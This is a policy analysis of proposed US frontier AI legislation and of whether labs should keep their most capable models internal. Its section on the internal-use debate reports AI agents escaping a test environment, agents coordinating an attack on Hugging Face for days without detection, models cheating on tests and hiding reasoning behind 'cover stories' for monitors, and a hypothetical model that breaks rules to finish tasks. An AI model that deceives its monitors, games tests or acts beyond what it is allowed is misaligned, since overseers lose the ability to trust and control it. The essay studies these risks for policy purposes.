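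| SAFE, draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Setting safety standards and blocking models that are unacceptably dangerous | Tests before internal deployment |

Under FRONTIER, the imaginary company would mainly have to explain its practices. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the July version by Rep. Trahan's office, says a large developer's framework must cover the security of weights and decisions about internal use, among other subjects. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that large developers would need an annual independent audit and the largest, perhaps five companies, continuing assessment. A developer would count as large if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. The revenue threshold is a tenth of California's, but a company with no sales would still not meet it.

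Trahan's revision would expand the bill's incident reporting and add the rules on AI that builds new models, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill's Republican co-author, Rep. Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes.

MONITOR would give the government firmer control over which models reach the public. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A clear statutory licence would answer some of the senators' questions about legal authority. But the imaginary company would never need the licence because it doesn't release its model, so MONITOR could increase the incentive to keep a model internal more than the other two bills.

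SAFE is the only one of the three that would require testing of the imaginary company's model before the company's own researchers could use it in their work. The evaluators would also be government employees, who would not depend on the company for business. CAISI could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities or the resources used to develop them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

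The draft bill relies on CAISI to use these strong powers well. Its evaluators would need to understand models that the companies themselves find hard to interpret, and they would need a reliable way to measure growth in order to limit it. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would put pressure on developers without requiring officials to predict each danger. Hugging Face, for example, might have had a clearer claim against OpenAI under such a rule.

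Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to CNA, it would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. No other federal body could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The draft covers internal models, but its threshold is very high, and officials might struggle to prove imminent harm from a model they had seen only in the company's own reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

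On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A company might then be able to sell the model before using it for that research, which would reverse the usual order. Rep. Greg Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI, so their law would apply to development itself.

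The proposals also differ on whether federal rules would override state law. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the original FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The revised version would keep stricter state laws, as would MONITOR and SAFE. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including California's.

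Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which may help the stronger proposals. But unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. According to Targeted News Service, Schiff introduced MONITOR on December 3, a month before it would lapse.

Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it at the end of January 2027, they would begin in late July 2028, about four months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but officials might not know which internal model to stop until government evaluators were working inside the companies.

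## Whether the most capable models should stay inside the companies

On November 24, 2026, Mills reported that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them to the public. Some wanted to stop training new models entirely. Others thought the companies could still fix the problems.

Mills doesn't name any of her sources on this debate or say how many of them held each view, so the people who want to stop training could be a large faction or a handful.

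The sources said the newest models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. They partly blamed reinforcement learning, because a model that earns rewards for passing tests also gets better at cheating on them. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

The public record supports the first claim, since OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July. The claim about hidden reasoning is harder to check. METR found early in 2026 that the strongest models still had to write down long chains of reasoning, but newer models may differ. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares some of the concern under his own name. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he expects the main auditing methods to work less well as models improve, and he expects models to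 get better at recognising when they are being tested.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had on November 18 described temporary halts in training and said it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to bring the model up to the company's safety standards. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

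Rep. Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Their testimony would help a good deal, because lawmakers could ask which models they meant and what they had seen those models do.

### The case for keeping models inside

People who want to keep the strongest models internal argue that release spreads dangerous abilities, that a small group of users is easier to monitor, and that a company can withdraw access if something goes wrong.

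The first premise is strongest for hacking. A model that finds software flaws is as useful to a criminal as to the people who maintain the software, and anyone who can query it can also try to distil it. The US government cut off public access to Anthropic's Claude Fable in June 2026 over security fears, as Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, recounts in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*.

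However, withholding a model only delays the spread of its abilities until another developer builds something similar. In November, Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base model predicted text about as well as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general sale in July (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Predicting text is only the first stage of training, and Microsoft may have benefited from its close ties to OpenAI. Still, such a lead may last only months. The delay is useful mainly if defenders know what is coming and use the time to fix their software.

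A company could also sell products built on the model without giving customers the model's full abilities. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions products for business, science and mathematics. This approach could work well for mathematics, where a customer mostly needs a proof. It would be harder for computer security, because a tool that finds flaws for a company to fix can also find them for an attacker.

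The second premise is that fewer users are easier to monitor. This is true of human users, because a company knows who its employees are and can log what they ask. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has built a system called Control Room that tracks the computing jobs its models run and lets staff stop them quickly.

A model with few human users can still have thousands of copies running. Only a small number of OpenAI staff had ever used the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, yet hundreds of agents running on it worked together for days before anyone at the company understood what they were doing. Restricting access to a few people also leaves fewer colleagues who might notice a leader misusing the model.

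The third premise is that a company can switch off an internal model. OpenAI did this with its research model in July. But a company can also switch off a public model if customers reach it only through the company's servers, as the suspension of Fable showed. The premise is therefore a good argument against publishing a model's weights but a weak one against selling access to it.

Withdrawing a model is more disruptive once it is public. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government over the bans on Fable and Mythos, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. A developer with thousands of such customers may hesitate to cut them off. Even after a withdrawal, hackers would still know about any software flaws they had found with the model, and rivals would still have any answers they had collected.

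### The case against keeping models inside

An unreleased model's weights are still a target for theft, and may be a more attractive one than a released model's, because a government that wants to use the model can't simply buy access. The company can put the model on an isolated network to reduce this risk, but connecting it to thousands of research jobs and the main code repository would undo much of the benefit.

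Keeping a model internal also prevents most outside researchers from finding its faults. Ball argues that developers learn to build good safeguards only from large-scale use by real people. He thinks that if Fable had stayed on sale, Anthropic could have quickly made the model's very strict safeguards less intrusive without losing safety. Ball took a job at OpenAI that month, and although he says the essay doesn't represent the company's views, OpenAI would benefit from the wide release he favours. Stix and colleagues, who have no such interest, argue that released models tend to go through more rounds of testing and receive feedback from a wider range of people, so a company may discover an internal model's faults only when the model fails during real work.

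Public users are best at finding faults they can see, such as a filter that blocks innocent questions or one that a clever prompt can defeat. They can't check whether agents inside a company could hide from its monitors. Two outside researchers found several faults of that kind at OpenAI in three weeks. A few evaluators with deep access may therefore be better than millions of customers at finding the dangers of internal use.

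The loss to defenders is more serious. Hashim writes that the NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos during the dispute between Anthropic and the White House, while its analysts were testing the model. If a national security agency can lose access, a hospital or a water company has little chance of getting it.

A developer can partly make up for this by giving defenders the model's findings. The AI companies that privately told the government about weaknesses in encryption did this, and officials could then warn everyone. This works well for software and standards that many organisations share, but poorly for one hospital's badly configured network, because somebody would have to run the model on that network to find the problem.

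The remaining objection is that a few companies could gain a large lead without anyone else knowing.

### How a hidden lead could grow

Stix and colleagues describe a loop in which a company uses its best model to do AI research, the research produces a better model, and the company uses that model to do more research. Much of the improvement could come from better algorithms, which don't require new data centres. Outsiders who watch for construction or large chip purchases would then see nothing unusual. They also couldn't test the new models, because none would be released.

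A calculation in the paper illustrates how fast progress could become. It assumes that algorithms normally improve threefold each year, so that after a year a developer needs only a third as much computation to get the same result. If AI did much of the research and the improvement rose to ninefold a year, the company would make a normal year's progress in half a year, because 9^(1/2) = 3.

Ninefold improvement in a year is double the usual rate of progress, not triple as Stix and colleagues say, because at the usual threefold a year it would take two years. Tripling the rate would give 27-fold improvement in a year, and a usual year's progress would take four months.

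The gap between internal and public models depends on the pace of progress and on how long the company waits before release:

gap = pace of progress × delay before release

Suppose a company releases each model to the public six months after its staff get it. The public is then six months of progress behind. If progress becomes twice as fast and the delay stays the same, the public is behind by what used to be a year of progress, even though the company has become no more secretive. Halving the delay to three months would return the gap to its original size.

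For the gap to keep growing, several things would have to be true:

- AI would have to speed up the parts of research that limit progress, and not only the writing of code.
- Each improvement would have to make the next one come faster. A single doubling would widen the gap once and then leave it at its new size.
- Companies would have to keep the delay before release from shrinking as quickly as the pace rises.
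- No rival could release a model close to the leader's best.

There is now some evidence for the first condition. In a November study, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The central estimate happens to match the pace in Stix and colleagues' example, but that example was about algorithms, while METR measured scores on well-specified tasks.

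The study also shows how much outsiders can miss. Anthropic's published estimate for its Haiku 5.5 model was a 1.7-fold acceleration, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it counted unreleased models. Thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The public learned of it only because Anthropic invited METR in. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the company's heavy cuts to the published study. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

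OpenAI has let outsiders see part of its lead. In November it published the "log-perplexity" of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen (lower is better). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's models started to produce major mathematical results at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores mean that the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from about 37 to 47 per cent. Thezvi describes a huge improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model.

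### Reasons to doubt a growing lead

Limited computing power could slow the loop, because AI researchers still have to test their ideas by training models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* illustrated the shortage in October 2025. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year, and that one very large training run would have used around half of them for three months. By another estimate, answering users took 44 per cent of the company's computing power. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers, it would have had about 1.8 times as much computing power for research, but it would have lost the income that pays for the chips.

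Those figures are more than a year old, and the companies have bought many chips since. METR found no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the study, and it said it wasn't confident in the finding.

Human work could also be a limit. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, has modelled the effect of speeding up coding but not other tasks. If researchers spend half their time on coding and half on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding would only double their output. This helps explain how staff at Anthropic could report being 12 times as productive while the company's models improved only about twice as fast. The limit would disappear if AI learned to do the other half of the work too.

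Competition gives companies a strong reason to release their models. Ball points out that a developer recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before rivals catch up and prices fall. The money also pays for more research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. A company without this revenue would soon have fewer chips than its rivals.

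A company can stay competitive without selling its best model, though. It can use its newest model for research and sell the previous one, as long as the older model is about as good as what its rivals sell. If every leading company did this, customers could be using models well behind the ones inside the companies, with nothing better to buy.

Until recently, the companies' own reports were another reason for doubt. OpenAI attributes most of its sharp improvement in text prediction in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a marked speed-up from AI but put it at less than double.

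Anthropic's wording reassured readers too much. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators in that version. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's previous report, from February, for relying on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, and for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

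METR's own estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies' models are tuned more closely to the tests.

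A large acceleration at Anthropic is therefore likely but not certain. The gap would keep growing only if the acceleration reinforced itself, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

### Four policies for the same model

Suppose a company has trained a model that can break into well-defended computer systems and doubles the pace of the company's research. The model also sometimes breaks rules to finish a task. The nearest rival will have an equally capable model in six months.

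The company could sell access to everyone, with filters against misuse. It could give access to 50 chosen organisations that defend important systems. It could keep the model for its own staff, supervised by outsiders with the power to stop its use. Or it could stop training this model and any successor, and let staff use the existing version only for limited work.

| Policy | Risks it lowers | Risks it raises or leaves in place |
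| --- | --- | --- |
| General release | A secret lead; undiscovered faults in the filters; defenders without help | Raises misuse and distillation; leaves the dangers of internal use |
| Restricted release | Misuse by the public; attacks on the chosen organisations | Raises the risk of leaks through those organisations; leaves everyone else without direct help |
| Internal use under outside supervision | Misuse by customers; distillation; a secret lead | Leaves theft and unauthorised actions possible; deprives defenders of the model |
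| No further training | More dangerous successors; an accelerating research loop | Leaves the existing weights to steal; lets rivals catch up and overtake |

General release would be a bad first step for this model. An attacker could use it on the first day, whereas a company that learns of a flaw may need weeks to repair its systems. Filters would stop some attackers, but the developer would be relying on them before it knew much about how they fail. The argument for release becomes much stronger after six months, when a rival has a similar model and withholding this one protects people less.

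A restricted release would let defenders use those six months, but each additional organisation with access increases the risk of a leak. If each of the 50 had a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 per cent. With ten organisations it would be about 10 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the leak of Mythos Preview through a contractor shows that such leaks do happen.

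Somebody also has to choose which organisations get access. When OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the government approved customers one by one, according to Hashim. Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved for wider release. Published criteria for access would make it harder for officials to favour their friends and let a small hospital argue that it qualified.

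Supervised internal use would be the better choice if the model's main danger were its habit of breaking rules, because the company could run it in an isolated environment where supervisors could watch it. Unsupervised internal use could be the most dangerous of the four policies. The model would have broader permissions inside the company than any customer would give it, and its research could extend the company's lead without anyone outside noticing. Supervisors would need to monitor how much the model was speeding up research, as well as whether it was breaking rules.

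For this model, the most sensible approach would be to combine a restricted release to defenders with outside supervision of the company's own use. The two policies deal with different dangers, and neither makes the other harder to carry out.

Of the four policies, only stopping training directly prevents a more dangerous successor. If the company stopped alone, its rival would catch up in six months and could then go further, possibly with weaker safeguards. Many people who want to stop therefore want companies to agree to stop together. Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, but the company told investors that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to thezvi.

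Pachocki has proposed common limits based on log-perplexity and other measures. Companies would agree not to train past a certain score until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He expects new and unpredictable abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date, and that scores from different companies are not directly comparable. Pachocki acknowledges that log-perplexity also does not measure improvements made after the first stage of training. A company could stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking.

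The choice between supervised use and stopping depends heavily on whether Mills's sources are right about hidden reasoning. Supervisors can manage a model that breaks rules if they can see its plans. If the strongest models can already hide their plans, supervisors would have to rely on isolating them and catching harmful actions as they happen. Training a more capable model would then make both harder.
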